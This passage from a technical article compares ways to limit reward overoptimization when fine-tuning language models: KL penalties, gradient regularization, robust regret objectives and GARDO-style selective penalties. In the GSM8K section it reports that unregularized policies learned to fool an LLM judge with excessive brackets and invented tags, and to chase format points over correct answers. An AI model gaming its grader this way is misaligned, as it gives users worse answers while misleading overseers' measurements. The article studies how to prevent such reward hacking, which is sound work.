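| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
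| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, but its lead over the KL penalty was under two points for the two smaller models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers repeated the whole process three times, including the supervised training and the reward model. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Results varied far more between repetitions than between these two methods, with the KL penalty's win rate ranging from 25 to 39 percent. In the repetition with the most accurate reward model, resets did best.

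The KL penalty appears to do more than act as another form of early stopping. The researchers stopped every run early, based on its win rate on training prompts, yet the unregularized runs still trailed the penalized ones by 4 to 9 points. Part of that gap may come from tuning, since the penalized runs used the best of several coefficients.

These results provide little evidence about length bias. Responses couldn't exceed 106 tokens, the win rates aren't corrected for length, and the judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, also supplied the training labels. If it favors longer responses, the reward model could have learned that preference from the labels, and the resulting length would be counted as quality.

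### A rule and a judge on the same math problems

The most informative comparison uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained some policies with a reward from a rule that checked the final answer, and others with a reward from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response and scored correctness from 1 to 5. Both rewards included points for following the required format. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

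| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the rule supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the judge supplied the reward, training without a penalty left the larger model unable to answer the problems, while the penalized run gained 18 points over the starting model. Unregularized policies had learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

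The collapse to 1.9 percent comes from a single run, but the 0.5B figures average three seeds and show the same trend. The comparison probably understates how well the KL penalty can work, because the researchers took β = 0.05 from their earlier experiments and did not tune it for math. A smaller β might have reduced accuracy less with the rule.

A better judge also helped. Gradient regularization with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge reached about the same accuracy as unregularized training with a 4-billion-parameter judge, in about the same total time.

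### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Several 2025 recipes for training models to reason had no KL penalty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) discuss two of them in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Open-Reasoner-Zero improved reasoning using ordinary PPO with rule-based rewards. DAPO removed the KL penalty from GRPO-style training on long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that a large divergence from the initial model is acceptable if it supports better reasoning.

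A rule that compares the final answer with a known solution gives no credit for length, confidence or polish, so extra text raises the score only if it helps the policy reach the right answer. Such a rule avoids most of the errors that the KL penalty guards against, but the penalty still restrains learning and requires keeping a reference model in memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a small project on science and math reasoning, dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model would not both fit on its two processors.

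Among large open-weight models in 2025, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 omitted the KL penalty, while Kimi K2 kept it for stability, according to Ackermann and colleagues. Smaller projects also differ. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) sets the KL coefficient β to 0 and rewards correct answers, with a small bonus for format. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent overoptimization.

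Rule-based rewards also have weaknesses. In the GSM8K runs, a response could earn up to 3 points for following the format rules but only 2 for a correct answer. Unregularized policies mostly optimized for format, which was easier to learn, and became somewhat less accurate as a result.

An answer checker can also make mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes this case with a simplified policy that chooses among good and bad answers. A KL penalty on how the policy divides probability between the two pulls the log-odds of a bad answer toward the reference policy's, at a rate proportional to the gap. For example, if the reference policy is wrong 30 percent of the time, the penalty reduces errors when an unreliable checker has pushed them up to 60 percent, but increases them when a good checker has cut them to 10 percent. The penalty is therefore worth having only if the checker is bad enough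 to make the policy worse than the reference.

A KL penalty can also stabilize training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch with GRPO became less accurate when the researchers removed the penalty and rewarded only the final result. That penalty compared the policy with the recent version that had generated the training responses, so it stabilized repeated updates on the same data but did not limit how far the policy could move in total from a fixed reference. A developer who drops the KL penalty because the rewards are reliable may still need something to keep training stable.

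### Long answers caused by GRPO's averaging

Responses can also grow longer when training doesn't use a learned reward model. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and, in its standard form, divides the response's total contribution by its number of tokens, as the formula in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) shows.

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Advantage divided by length |
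|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 200 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Correct, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −1 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

The rule gives both wrong answers the same score, but training pushes the short one down five times as hard. This has the same effect as scoring long wrong answers above short ones. If training could adjust each response separately, wrong answers would become longer on average and correct answers would become shorter.

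Fixing this requires changing the averaging, because the reward in the example has no length bias to remove. Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, which removes GRPO's normalization terms. Length growth concentrated in wrong answers would suggest that the averaging is the cause, whereas a grader that favors length would more typically lengthen correct and wrong answers alike.

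The same formula also divides the KL term by response length. A 1,000-token response that averages 0.1 nats per token has a total log-ratio of 100 nats, but it enters the loss as 0.1. The same β therefore penalizes KL much less in this form of GRPO than in the objective that subtracts the whole response's KL, and the penalty weakens further as responses get longer.

### Changing the reward instead of limiting the policy

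Wang and colleagues make a more general case against the KL penalty. They argue that a policy confined to a limited region still maximizes a flawed reward. They call the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without fixing the reward, and they propose an objective that accounts for uncertainty in the reward scores.

One method chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all sets of scores within a total distance δ of the reward model's scores for a prompt. A policy's regret under a set of scores is how far its average reward falls below that of the best policy for those scores. When δ is near zero, the chosen policy always gives the top-scoring response. As δ grows, it spreads probability over more responses, starting with those that score nearly as well.

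This idea helps with the question about why ice floats, but less than the KL penalty does. The proxy scores were 2 for the padded answer, 1 for the short correct one and 0 for the wrong one. With δ = 1, the policy always pads. With δ = 3, it gives the padded answer two thirds of the time and the short one a third of the time. Average true quality is then 0.67, the best any δ achieves, because larger values also give some probability to the wrong answer. The KL penalty reached 0.75 at its best coefficient.

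The KL penalty does better here because the reference policy already gave the short answer 60 percent of the time, and the exact robust solution ignores the reference policy. The robust solution also never makes a lower-scoring response more likely than a higher-scoring one, so it can hedge against length bias but can't reverse a ranking that length bias has got wrong.

A more common robust method maximizes a policy's reward under the worst plausible scores. Wang and colleagues prove that minimizing regret does at least as well as this method whenever the reward model ranks responses correctly. That condition fails when length bias leads the reward model to score a padded, worse answer above a better one.

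The version for language models adds a bonus to the rewards of sampled responses. The bonus favors high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives, so training is less likely to settle on a single answer. The researchers tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using a separate reward model for the gold reward. Averaged over five seeds, gold reward peaked at 1.43 points above the starting policy, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the worst-case method.

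None of these runs included a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't test whether changing the reward works better than limiting the policy. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to estimate δ and tune the other settings. A developer with access to such a model could use it to choose β or decide when to stop.

### The case for keeping a limit

Each alternative works best against a particular kind of error. Gradient regularization targets sharp errors, and a robust method needs an estimate of how large the errors are. A KL penalty doesn't require the developer to know which feature the policy will exploit. For example, a developer would have had little reason to expect invented tags to fool the GSM8K judge, which could see the correct answer. The penalty does rely on very large errors being rare enough.

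Wang and colleagues also rely on KL divergence, though they don't penalize it. Their δ grows with the policy's measured KL divergence from the reference, because they expect the reward model to become less accurate as the policy moves away. They support this with the bound

average error ≤ (1/λ)·[ KL + log E( e^(λ·error) ) ],

where the left side averages over the policy's responses, the expectation on the right is over the reference policy's, and λ is any positive number. The bound says nothing when errors have a heavy upper tail, because the expectation is then infinite. Quality could still fall under every method they tested once the policy had moved far enough, so their method postpones the need to stop but doesn't remove it.

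A compromise is to apply the KL penalty only where the proxy reward seems unreliable. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generation. It compares the proxy reward's ranking of each image within a batch with the average ranking from two other reward models, and treats an image as suspicious if the proxy ranks it much higher. For example, an image might beat 95 percent of the batch on the proxy reward but only 40 percent on the others. Penalizing roughly the most suspicious tenth of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking in the paper's experiments. The method also updates the reference policy periodically so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress.

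This works only if the graders make different mistakes. One of the proxy rewards in *GARDO* measures whether text in an image is legible, while the two other models score appearance and fit to the prompt. But reward models for text are often trained on similar preference data. If they all favor long answers, their scores for a padded answer will agree, and the penalty won't apply to it.
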